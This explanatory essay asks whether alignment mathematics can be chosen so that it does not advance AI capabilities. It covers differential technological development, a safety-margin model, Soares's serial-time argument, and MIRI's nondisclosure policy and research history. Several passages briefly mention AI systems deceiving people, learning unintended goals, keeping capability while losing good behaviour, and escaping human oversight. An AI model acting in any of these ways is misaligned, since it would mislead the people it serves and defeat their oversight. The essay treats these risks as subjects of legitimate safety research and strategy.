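# Can mathematics that helps AI alignment without advancing AI capabilities be identified and prioritised?

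## What the question asks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Part of it is mathematical. Some mathematicians and funders, including new institutes for mathematical AI safety, want to identify the mathematics that helps with alignment without also helping anyone build more powerful AI. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) asks his colleagues which theorems are worth proving, and answers branch by branch: logic and game theory for cooperation between AI systems, probability for the theory of agents, algebra for the concepts inside a trained model, and analysis and geometry for how training works. He looks for the problems whose solutions could do the most good, and his list could change if the harm those solutions might do were subtracted.

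Levine mentions a system that recommends content. Its developers want it to benefit users but measure success by the time users spend on the platform, so material that leaves people angry or anxious can score well. Alignment research here might mean finding a better measure of benefit, or looking inside the trained system to see what it really favours. The second is an example of interpretability, which means working out what a trained neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical parameters) computes and how the network represents it. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever it is used for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes capability research as training stronger models and running the experiments that find better methods. A training method that makes the recommender better at predicting what people will watch raises its capabilities,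 whether or not the predictions benefit viewers.

Suppose a mathematician, hoping to find out what such a system favours, develops a general theory of what neural networks learn from their training data. An engineer at another company uses it to choose better training data and gets a stronger model for the same money. The theory's capability side effect is how much closer it brings more powerful AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists such side effects among the risks of joint safety research between countries, and adds that they could be a reason for a country not to pursue some projects even alone.

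### Differential technological development

Research like the mathematician's theory is dual-use, meaning that people can use it either to protect against a danger or to increase it. The best-known proposal for dealing with such research comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because no ban would be fully effective in a world of many independent powers, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, a policy he called differential technological development. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics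 while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted work that helps attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, unless a trusted country does it.

Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators, with low-emission energy as the model case. It recommends advancing safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes ahead of the technologies that create the risk. Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, explains in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development* that a safety technology modifies the harmful technology itself, as carbon capture does with a power station. Alignment research fits that description. In the forum post announcing the paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs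 and colleagues see merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and techniques, so a theorem may fit it too.

The approach requires anticipating what a technology will do and changing the timing of its arrival, both of which Sandbrink and colleagues find "sometimes viable". The abstract as revised in December 2023 makes an even more modest claim, that the approach is one lens for generating options, which then need wider scrutiny. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, gives the approach a new name but keeps both requirements.

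Changing the timing of mathematics mostly has to mean speeding work up. Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and concludes that they tend to fail when the technology is light, cheap to develop and easy to spread. One of his cases is very close to mathematics. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption, and largely failed because algorithms and code are so portable. A published theorem is at least as portable, so there is little hope of withdrawing it. Whoever wants the protective mathematics to come first therefore has to choose well at the start.

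Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks the difficulty is in choosing the right technologies. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Some well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, partly because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology, and Nielsen suspects that few people would class it that way now. He does accept some clear cases, such as flame-retardant building materials, but these are already in use, while a branch of pure mathematics is usually several steps away from any use.

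### The safety margin

Let C be the time until dangerous AI arrives and A the time that alignment research still needs. The safety margin is

M = C − A.

M is positive if the research finishes first and negative if it comes too late. Work that shortens A by *a* and C by *c* changes the margin by *a* − *c*, because the new margin is (C − *c*) − (A − *a*), which equals M + (*a* − *c*). In Bostrom's neutral case, *a* equals *c*.

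If dangerous AI is 15 years off and alignment research needs 18, M is −3. A theory that saves alignment researchers two years but brings dangerous AI half a year closer raises M to −1.5, which is an improvement, but the research would still finish too late. Nobody knows C or A, so in practice the value of a piece of work is how much it raises the probability that M ends up above zero. M measures only whether the research is ready in time. As Nielsen notes, aligning one AI system does nothing to align the systems that someone's enemies build.

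*c* counts as a loss even though safe AI also has to be built. The reason, given in the Alignment Forum's entry on *differential intellectual progress*, is that safe AI requires progress on both building AI and making it safe, while unsafe AI requires only progress on building it.

The subtraction works only if *a* and *c* stand for total effects, because C and A are connected. Safety researchers use AI systems in their own work, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, they have each generation of systems for half as long. Shortening C can therefore lengthen A, which cancels some of the apparent *a*. Automation may add to the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that AI systems doing AI research could speed up both capabilities and safety work, but that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Saving labour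 may also save no time. If A is long because of serial work, whose steps must follow one another, then help with any other part of alignment research leaves *a* at zero.

### Four readings of "does not advance capabilities"

Read strictly, the phrase means that *c* is zero, so the work does not bring dangerous AI any closer. A looser reading allows a *c* that is negligible compared with everything else that advances AI. Some people would accept a sizeable *c* as long as *a* exceeds it, so that the margin grows. A funder with a limited budget will also want to know whether *a* − *c* is larger than the same people and money could achieve on other work.

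These readings can give different verdicts on the same work. Imagine three projects of equal cost, with invented figures in months.

| Project | *a* | *c* | *a* − *c* | Is *c* zero? | Is *c* negligible? | Does *a* exceed *c*? | Best of the three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Y | 9 | 0.2 | 8.8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Z | 12 | 7 | 5 | no | no | yes | no |

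X is the only project with no side effect, but it adds the least to the margin. A funder who insisted on a *c* of zero would fund X and get less than half the benefit of Y. Z passes the test that *a* exceeds *c*, but it is still a poor use of money while Y is available.

The requirement that *c* be zero is also very hard to meet. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a forum post on the aims of safety research, most research labelled "capabilities" or "safety" has implications for both. Whether *c* is negligible depends on what is holding AI progress back. In *Math Capabilities Could Be Differentially Good For Alignment*, Beren (2026) argues that mathematics is mostly not the constraint, because progress comes from more computing power, scaling up and adjusting existing recipes, and better data, and the mathematics involved is often at the level of a basic college course. If that is right,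 even a theorem with an obvious use in training might bring powerful AI only slightly closer.

Beren's own conclusion needs less than that. Beren claims that theoretical understanding is effectively necessary for alignment but only helpful for most capability research, so *a* exceeds *c*. Beren concedes that people who understood how neural networks learn and generalise would probably also know how to improve them, and treats this as an unavoidable downside. Beren calls the note "shower thoughts", and it offers no measurements. It is also about training AI models to be good at mathematics, which is a different decision from choosing a branch for human mathematicians to work on. The reasoning applies to the second decision only to the extent that the extra mathematics, whoever or whatever produces it, goes to the people working on alignment.

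### Direct and indirect side effects

A side effect is direct when the mathematics itself improves AI, as when a theorem about learning leads to a better training method. It is indirect when the improvement comes through something else the work produces, such as trained people or software. Levine reminds mathematicians that their students become AI engineers, who use the mathematicians' theorems as tools. A capability project can also reuse software written to check a safety proof.

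Training data is a less obvious route. Levine gives the example of an AI system for proving inequalities, which its developers train on a large stock of worked proofs. Mathematicians who write detailed formal proofs for a safety project produce the same kind of material. Prestige is another route. Beren notes that skills with no direct bearing on AI research, such as protein folding or playing video games, still favour capabilities indirectly when they bring AI companies revenue or attention, and so more funding. A model that settles a famous conjecture presumably has the same effect. Joint projects are a further route. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that a rival can gain from the knowledge and resources that partners share for the collaboration.

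Indirect side effects alone make *c* nonzero, because any active field trains people. They matter less in a comparison of two mathematical projects. If a project in logic and one in geometry train similar numbers of people and attract similar attention, these effects add similar amounts to each project's *c* and cancel in the comparison. They don't cancel if one project produces something unusual, such as a large library of machine-checked proofs.

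### Branches, programmes, results and publications

Advice to favour some mathematics over other mathematics can apply to units of very different sizes. Levine addresses his readers by branch, which suits an invitation because a probabilist wants to know what a probabilist could do. But a branch is a coarse unit for estimating *c*, because the linear algebra and calculus that Beren names as the everyday mathematics of AI are also used routinely in nearly every other quantitative field.

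A research programme is narrower than a branch of mathematics. It is a group of people working on connected problems towards a stated aim. One example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs, decisions and self-reference are for an agent that is part of its world. A programme's aim and members give some evidence of how its results will be used, which a branch does not.

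One can assess a single result by reading the theorem and asking who could use it and for what. By then the work is done and the money spent, and the remaining decision is about publication. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* concludes that dual-use research calls for secrecy or careful disclosure. A theorem's *a* and *c* can both depend on who reads it. Showing it to only a dozen alignment researchers may keep much of its *a* and remove most of its *c*, while posting it openly is likely to increase both.

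Estimates improve as the unit narrows from a branch of mathematics to a programme to a single theorem, but fewer decisions remain. A funder choosing between branches has the most choice but the weakest evidence. This is one reason to take seriously Nielsen's advice to re-evaluate such judgements regularly and get independent evaluations from diverse sources. Repeated evaluation works better for a programme, which a funder can stop, than for a theorem that is already published.

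### Three views and four points of dispute

One view is that alignment needs mathematics that capability research can do without. Its supporters mainly need *a* to exceed *c*, as Beren claims, though the argument about what holds AI progress back gives some support to the claim that *c* is negligible. The opposing view is that a theory able to align an AI would also help to build one. If so, a large *a* brings a large *c*, so nobody can promise that the most important theories will have little or no side effect, and the most one can hope for is that *a* exceeds *c*. Others hold that projects should be compared one by one. They distrust general verdicts in either direction and ask whether a given project's *a* − *c* is higher than that of the alternatives.

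People disagree on four points. The first is how far AI progress depends on new mathematics, which determines the size of *c*. The second is whether the same theorems help both alignment and capabilities, which determines whether *a* can be large without *c* also being large. The third is whether anyone can predict the later uses of a piece of mathematics. If nobody can, estimates of *a* and *c* made before the work begins are of little use. The fourth is what a funder should pay for and what a researcher should publish, which people can dispute even if they agree on all the estimates and on how uncertain they are.

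## The view that alignment needs mathematics that capability research does not

Beren Millidge's note of September 2026 turns on the difference between understanding a system and getting it to work. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capability progress comes mainly from more computing power, better data and empirical adjustment of existing methods.
2. Deep understanding of AI systems helps capability research, but capability research can progress without it.
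3. Alignment cannot succeed without deep understanding.
4. Extra mathematics mostly adds to understanding.

Therefore extra mathematics speeds up alignment more than it speeds up capabilities.

Supporters back the premise about capability progress with examples from the history of AI. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an independent researcher building a mathematical theory of agents, says that people found several components of modern neural networks mostly by trial and error and still have no good theory of why they work. Her examples include the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

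Even if all four premises are granted, the argument has a gap. Understanding as a whole could be indispensable to alignment, yet the next theorem could save alignment researchers one month and a company training its next model three months. Beren therefore needs a claim about the next piece of mathematics, and he makes one based on what each side is short of. Many alignment programmes, especially agent foundations, seem to him to be short of mathematical skill in particular, because they have to prove things about unknown agents in very general settings. He thinks capability research mostly does not have this shortage.

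The case is weaker for mathematics about neural networks themselves, which Beren concedes would probably help to improve them too. He accepts this because he sees no serious way to align networks that nobody understands. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a forum post of May 2026, defends a similar thesis, and one commenter objects that many theoretical results are "not yet useful for capabilities", which is different from having no capability benefits. The commenter's example is singular learning theory, a geometric theory of how models learn, which might lead to better training algorithms if it were fully understood. A *c* that looks like zero may therefore turn out to be positive later, and it still reduces the safety margin if the capability benefit arrives before dangerous AI does.

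### Whether alignment can do without understanding

This view depends mostly on the premise that alignment cannot succeed by trial and error. Kosoy's main reason is that blind search tends to find capability but not alignment. A process that keeps whatever succeeds in an open environment will eventually produce intelligent agents, as evolution produced the human brain, but nothing comparable leads it towards human values. Capability researchers can also measure progress by testing models on hard mathematics and programming problems, since a model usually has to be fairly intelligent to do well on them, whereas nobody has an equally convenient measure of alignment.

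Another argument concerns the consequences of failure. Companies can patch a language model after users find a way round its restrictions, because everyone survives the failure. Kosoy points out that this method ends with the first failure that kills everyone. A review posted under Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) uses this point to distinguish "fragile" methods, which are good enough if people can correct a system after each failure, from "robust" methods, which are necessary if even one failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer thinks that fragile, surface-level methods are often sufficient to advance capabilities but unlikely to be sufficient for alignment, which is the same asymmetry that Beren describes, supported by a different argument.

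Kosoy adds that measurements alone don't allow reliable extrapolation. A trend can hold for years and then break when the system enters a different regime, and researchers need a theory to foresee the break. She compares AI with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without the physics, scientists would have only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, and people could argue indefinitely about what caused what.

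Not all understanding is useful in this way, however. Ngo expects most scientific work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, to be useful mainly for designing better optimisers. He favours research on what happens inside the trained model, and on its worst behaviour instead of its average behaviour. If he is right, the premise that mathematics adds to understanding is too broad, because a theorem about the speed of training also adds to understanding but probably helps capability research more than alignment.

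Some people doubt that alignment needs a theory at all. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a "craft" of alignment that is not rigorous but works on present systems. Researchers would use each aligned system to help align the next, and this could continue as long as the craft stayed ahead of capabilities. Beren admits that people might muddle through like this but finds it unlikely and precarious. The disagreement is about systems more powerful than any that researchers have tested, so success with present ones cannot settle it. According to *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, existing methods may be enough if alignment is easy, and guarantees become more valuable the harder it is. On this view, part of the value of alignment mathematics is protection in case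 alignment is hard, so someone who expects it to be easy can reasonably give the mathematics lower priority.

### Serial time

Soares thinks most dual-use research does more harm than good, because it speeds up the wrong part of alignment. His 2022 post argues against the common defence that such research does good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities.

In Soares's simplified model, aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks a more realistic figure is 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years divide into four pieces that each take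 25 years, however many people work on them, because the steps must be done in order.

Let S be the length of the longest chain, P the parallel work in person-years, and n the number of people doing the parallel work competently. Alignment research finishes when its slower part finishes, so

A = max(S, P/n).

With S = 25, P = 900 and n = 180, the parallel work takes 5 years and A is 25. If AGI is 26 years away, M = C − A = 26 − 25 = +1. Suppose a research programme completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, which is nine-tenths of the labour of alignment, but brings AGI two years closer. Its *c* is two years, so C falls to 24. Its *a* is zero because the chains are no shorter, so A stays at 25 and M becomes −1.

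The last two rows of this table extend the example to work on the chains themselves.

| Case | C | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 26 | 25 | +1 |
| All parallel work done, AGI two years sooner | 24 | 25 | −1 |
| One chain four years shorter, AGI two years sooner | 24 | 25 | −1 |
| All four chains four years shorter, AGI two years sooner | 24 | 21 | +3 |

Serial research with a side effect can therefore be well worth doing, but only if it shortens every chain that is delaying the result. If four equally long chains are delaying it, a breakthrough on one saves no time until someone shortens the other three.

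The verdict on parallel work also depends on having enough people to do it. With fewer than 36 competent researchers, the 900 person-years of parallel work would take longer than the chains. With 30, it would take 30 years and M would start at −4. A programme that finished the parallel work would then raise M to −1, even after bringing AGI two years closer. Soares imagines a capability researcher who expects the best minds to turn to alignment once AGI is near. Soares doubts that they will, but says that even if they did, they could not make up for missing serial time.

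Soares thinks some alignment work is serial. In his view, general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each needed someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. He adds that fields tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a generation trained on them is skilled enough to see the problem and young enough to start again. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it. One commenter remarked that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, but that many engineers can help at once once someone has worked out how to do it in principle.

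This is an argument for starting on the mathematics early, but the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. Soares's rule of thumb is that observing the behaviour of modern systems is parallel and finding the right concepts is serial. Commenters pointed out that interpretability may have serial parts too, such as finding the best way to interpret a given kind of network. They added that people may need the results of parallel research to find the serial problems.

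Another commenter asked whether building AGI also has serial steps. If it does, research that contributes only to the parallel part of capabilities would not change C. Beren's view that computing power and data determine when AGI arrives raises a similar doubt. If that view is right, most alignment research can't bring AGI two years closer, whether the research is serial or parallel. The loss that Soares fears is then less likely, even though Beren and Soares are on the same side.

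### The exception for agent foundations

Soares is more favourable to agent foundations, even where it might advance capabilities, and gives four reasons. Its alignment progress is much more serial than most of the field's. If it succeeded well enough to boost capabilities, it would probably have brought a lot of alignment progress too, particularly on the danger that an AI's abilities carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. The people who do it don't usually publish record-breaking machine learning results, so he trusts them more to keep a dangerous advance to themselves. And machine learning researchers are focused on other things, so if a breakthrough did leak, they would be less likely to rush to use it.

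Only the first two reasons concern the mathematics. The other two concern who was doing agent foundations in 2022 and who was ignoring it, and both could change even if the theorems stayed the same. For instance, a large increase in funding would attract notice and bring in new people with different habits. Soares himself attaches the condition that researchers avoid publishing large advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer. He also guesses that the research won't work, though he thinks it is worth attempting.

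He also warns that unusual research, if it brings AGI closer at all, may bring it a lot closer, because nobody else was about to have the same idea. Mainstream research usually makes less difference, since someone else would have got there a few months or years later. Suppose a mainstream project has a 50% chance of bringing AGI 0.2 years closer, and an unusual one has a 1% chance of bringing it ten years closer. Both have an average *c* of 0.1 years. If the safety margin is +1 year, only the unusual project can turn it negative. If the margin is +0.1 years, the mainstream project has a 50% chance of turning it negative. Soares advises both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

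### Manheim's defence

In 2023 David Manheim defended mathematical AI safety against the view, which he attributed to MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, that too little time remained for it to matter. Manheim called this view premature, arguing that many safety projects in machine learning investigate problems that foundational researchers had identified years before, and that nobody knows how much time is left for the mathematics to help. People who predict that only a few years remain for safety work assume that governance will fail to slow AI progress. If progress is slow, fundamental work has more time to become useful.

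He also distinguished AGI from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks limited deployment, human oversight and policy changes might keep roughly human-level systems in check for a decade or even two, but he doesn't expect these measures or present alignment techniques to control a superintelligence. A mathematician who replied to him similarly described alignment as a series of waves of problems. Solving one only leads to the next, and intuition about present systems may be of little use by the fourth or fifth.

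Manheim does not want money taken from work on current models. He wrote that such work was no longer badly short of funds, and that the people likely to contribute to the mathematics are not all equally suited to machine learning research. If that is still true, little work on current models is lost when a mathematician works on agent foundations instead. More would be lost if that person could do either job well.

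He ends by calling this research some of the least relevant to capabilities in AI safety, and therefore low-risk. But Ngo reports that MIRI kept its agent foundations work secret because it thought the work could advance capabilities. One commenter on Manheim's post had held back several ideas for more than a year for the same reason, and asked how anyone could tell in advance whether studying hypothetical planning methods would improve real ones.

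### Room for motivated conclusions

Estimates of *a* and *c* are easy to bias. Another commenter on Soares's post observed that most of the ways in which research could help alignment haven't happened yet, so researchers can reach any conclusion about its net effect and will usually want to conclude that their own work is good. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) describes the general problem. In its example, Oliver, who loves opera, argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares mainly about human welfare, he argues that the opera is best for that too. What is best for one purpose is rarely best for another, so she has reason to suspect that his enthusiasm came before his argument. There is the same reason to suspect a mathematician who concludes that the mathematics they already liked is also the safest and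 most useful to work on.

*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, an essay on efforts to improve the AI skills that safety research needs, describes an inconsistency of this kind. Some advocates say this work is very tractable because AI companies neglect it. When asked whether it could also speed the companies up, they reply that this is hard because the companies have already found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if the skills that safety research needs barely overlap with those the companies are improving, which is doubtful according to the essay.

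Soares is open to the same suspicion, since MIRI pioneered agent foundations and he singles it out as the work with tolerable side effects. But he also expects it to fail, which someone promoting a favourite project would be unlikely to say. MIRI's later choices also count in its favour, because an organisation that only wanted to justify its own mathematics would have kept working on it. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, shifted to more engineering-heavy research in 2017–2020, and then made policy and communications its top priority.

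The objection lowers confidence in every estimate of net effect, including estimates that a piece of work is harmful. It weakens narrower claims less, such as that a result would shorten a particular chain of serial work, or that nobody could use it to train a model without first solving some other problem. A sceptic can examine these claims without sharing the researcher's hopes. The essay on alignment-relevant capabilities recommends that people doing dual-use research seek out harsh critics and commit in advance to a policy for handling dangerous findings, and both would help here.

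### Mathematics that nobody needs

Capability researchers may ignore a branch of mathematics because it is irrelevant to AI. They have a great deal of money and would probably use any theory that was true and useful for AI. One commenter on *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* says that theory has hardly affected the development of deep learning in twenty-odd years. Such facts, which supporters of the mathematics take as a sign that it is harmless, fit equally well with its being irrelevant, in which case *a* is zero too. Another commenter thinks there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with AGI, because the hard part is turning the real problem into a mathematical one.

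Beren is more hopeful about that step. He thinks existing fields such as statistics, logic, random matrix theory and information geometry are more than enough to express both the problems and their likely solutions, though he concedes there may be unforeseen problems. He thinks the difficulty in developing a theory of deep learning is choosing simplified models that still behave like real networks.

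Others point to results. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, says that many of the agent foundations team's ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency among AI researchers. Manheim's examples include research on AI systems that learn a different goal from the intended one. He traces this research to earlier work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. A critic answered that the early work on Goodhart's law and on deception by AI systems was conceptual, not mathematical. Manheim replied that this was what people meant by mathematical AI research at the time, and that he didn't mind calling it foundational conceptual research instead. His reply reasonably defends the researchers, but it is much less useful to a funder choosing between theorems, because the examples show the value of careful concepts but don't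 show what the proofs added.

The best answer to the charge that the theory is useless is to show how it could be applied to real systems, and Kosoy describes three ways to Petillo. Researchers might one day combine a theory of agents with a theory of deep learning to argue that a given system is safe. They might use the theory of agents to design entirely new learning algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they might prove things about simplified algorithms and build practical ones by analogy, as people did with deep Q-learning, a method of learning by reward that is based on a simpler method with a well-developed theory.

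These routes show how *a* could be large, but they also give reason to doubt that *c* would be small. A new learning algorithm good enough to replace deep learning would advance capabilities, as deep Q-learning did. It becomes harder for supporters to claim that nobody else will have a use for the mathematics as they explain more convincingly how it will reach real systems.

### Too late to matter

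If AGI is ten years away and the chains take 25, M is −15. A result that takes ten years off every chain only raises M to −5. So serial mathematics can look like the worst investment on short timelines, even if nothing else could make alignment succeed. In a discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, one commenter was comfortable assuming that nobody will solve alignment in time, and said they would be much less keen on government intervention without that assumption.

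Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive partly answers this objection. A result that cuts A from 25 years to 22 changes the outcome only if AGI arrives between 22 and 25 years from now, so its value is the probability of that happening. Someone whose forecast is spread over many years may think that probability is high enough to justify the work, but it shrinks as forecasts shorten. Kosoy told Petillo that dangerous AI was probably still several decades off and that predictions of ten years or less were a little extreme. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* cites more recent forecasts by the AI Futures group, whose medians are June 2028 for an AI that automates programming and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher.

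Kosoy has another argument that depends less on her timelines. Even if regulation delays dangerous AI, someone has to use the extra time to find out how to align AI. A delay of *d* years raises C by *d*, so in the example with AGI ten years away, the delay would have to exceed 15 years to make the margin positive. If serial work has shortened the chains to 15 years by then, a delay of just over five years would be enough. Manheim's distinction between AGI and superintelligence has a similar effect. If oversight can contain the first human-level systems for ten or twenty years, the deadline for the mathematics is the arrival of systems that escape oversight.

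The remaining hope is that AI will do the serial work faster than people can. *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* predicts nearly superhuman AI mathematicians by early 2027, before AI can automate AI research. But one commenter on the post thinks alignment needs better concepts more than further proofs, and its author agrees. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes the part of the field that resembles philosophy as especially hard to evaluate, and says that even human researchers have a poor record with it. The chains in Soares's model are largely conceptual work, so they may be the last part of alignment research that AI speeds up.

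## The view that a theory able to align an AI would also help to build one

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI system will stay honest in situations that its training did not cover. The company cannot test every situation, so it needs a theory of how the system works. The theory has to explain how the system forms beliefs, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. It also has to explain how the system plans, because deception can serve another goal, and how it generalises from its training examples, because honesty in training may not carry over to new cases.

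An engineer who wants a more capable AI, and doesn't care whether it is honest, would want the same theory. If the theory explains how training produces accurate beliefs, the engineer can look for training that produces more of them. If it explains why a planner misses good plans, the engineer can improve the search. If it predicts how a model will generalise, the engineer can choose data that makes the model's skill in mathematics carry over to physics. The theory helps alignment because it describes belief, planning and generalisation correctly, and it helps the engineer for the same reason. So the more a theory helps alignment, the more it should help to build powerful AI.

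A theory of how the training data, the objective and the design of the network affect an AI would also help developers decide what to change, because they choose all three. The step from describing a process to improving it is doubtful when people can't control the process. For example, they can predict the tides very accurately but can't change them.

The argument still doesn't show whether such a theory would increase or reduce the safety margin. Let *u* be how much understanding a theory provides, and suppose that *a* and *c* both rise with *u*. Then no theory of this kind can have a large *a* and a *c* of zero. But if *a* = 6*u* and *c* = 2*u*, in months, each unit of understanding adds four months to the safety margin. If *a* = 2*u* and *c* = 6*u*, each unit removes four months. The argument gives no reason to prefer either pair of values. It also treats understanding as a single quantity,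 when a theory might explain an aspect of a system that matters much more to alignment than to capabilities, or the reverse.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

MIRI was concerned enough that understanding how to align an AI might also help to build one that it stopped publishing most of its work. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update*, published that November, that the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

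MIRI wanted to achieve what it called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. For example, mathematicians in 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today need not be, because Georg Cantor and others worked out clear concepts for it. MIRI wanted equally clear concepts for optimisation and for aiming an AI at a chosen task. Soares compared the possible results to two existing pieces of mathematics.

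One of Soares's comparisons was with interval arithmetic. Computers usually store a rounded number and carry the rounding error through a calculation. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound instead. If one quantity lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and another between 2.9 and 3.1, their product must lie between 5.51 and 6.51. The method doesn't speed up calculations, because computing both bounds takes extra work, but the user knows how large the error can be. If alignment theory turned out like this, Soares thought MIRI should spread it as widely as possible and encourage capability researchers to adopt it.

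The other was probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms, although probability theory alone can't recognise a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about it. If alignment theory turned out like this, publishing it widely might do harm. Soares thought it quite plausible that the right concepts would help both alignment and capabilities, and very difficult to predict what a given insight might lead to. He therefore favoured delay, possibly a very long one.

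Like Beren and Kosoy, he thought people could reach AGI without these concepts. But a theory that isn't needed to build AI can still speed up the work.

MIRI had other reasons for its new policy besides danger. Its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose capability implications they had not checked, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and worry about its implications later. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from them. He observed that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. But he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find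 it harder to recruit people and raise money, get less criticism from outside, and give less help to other alignment researchers, who might waste time rediscovering its results.

Some research stayed public. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed new posts on decision theory and "Embedded Agency", a series on agents that are part of their environment. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) named two theories as MIRI's most interesting public work of that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes reasoning when the truth may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses.

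MIRI's main private project looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. Soares wrote that the aim was not to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and that the new algorithms would not be used for tasks such as sorting cat pictures any time soon. Still, a new general way of building optimisers would interest people who want powerful AI, so the argument from shared understanding applies much more directly to this project than to most of what MIRI published.

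### What became of the research

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. In the 2020 update, as MIRI's executive director, he reported that it had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, but he thought progress had been too slow for a field working to a deadline. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project.

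The failure did not extend to agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale, with a team that stayed the same size in 2021–2022. But its leaders were losing hope in technical work generally. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that MIRI turned to policy and public communication because it had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development. After the release of ChatGPT, policymakers and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Its communications strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.

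Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in the institute's 2024 strategy update, arguing that research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She thought MIRI could use its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks to support regulation. A commenter on the update argued that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared similar basic assumptions. Their lack of success was therefore, in the commenter's view, only weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

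MIRI lost hope in its research partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made it more plausible to them that people could build catastrophic AI with few or no further algorithmic advances. It did not say that it had given up because the theory had proved dangerous. If few further advances are needed, capability researchers have less to gain from new theory, so *c* is smaller and one of MIRI's reasons for hiding its research is weaker. Soares had likewise written in 2018 that the capability risk of MIRI's work mattered less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI.

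MIRI accepted real disadvantages to keep the work private, so its fear of side effects was probably sincere. It is much harder to tell whether the fear was justified, because outsiders can't examine the unpublished results to see whether any of them would have helped a company train a stronger model. Even a complete archive might not settle the question, because MIRI was mainly worried about what a successful theory would do, and this project did not produce one. It is also impossible to tell from a single case whether secrecy contributed to the failure by keeping out criticism, or made the research faster, as MIRI had hoped.

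The published theories are also a biased sample. MIRI called its public work unrepresentative and had tried to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. If such checks worked at all, they skewed the published work towards harmless results.

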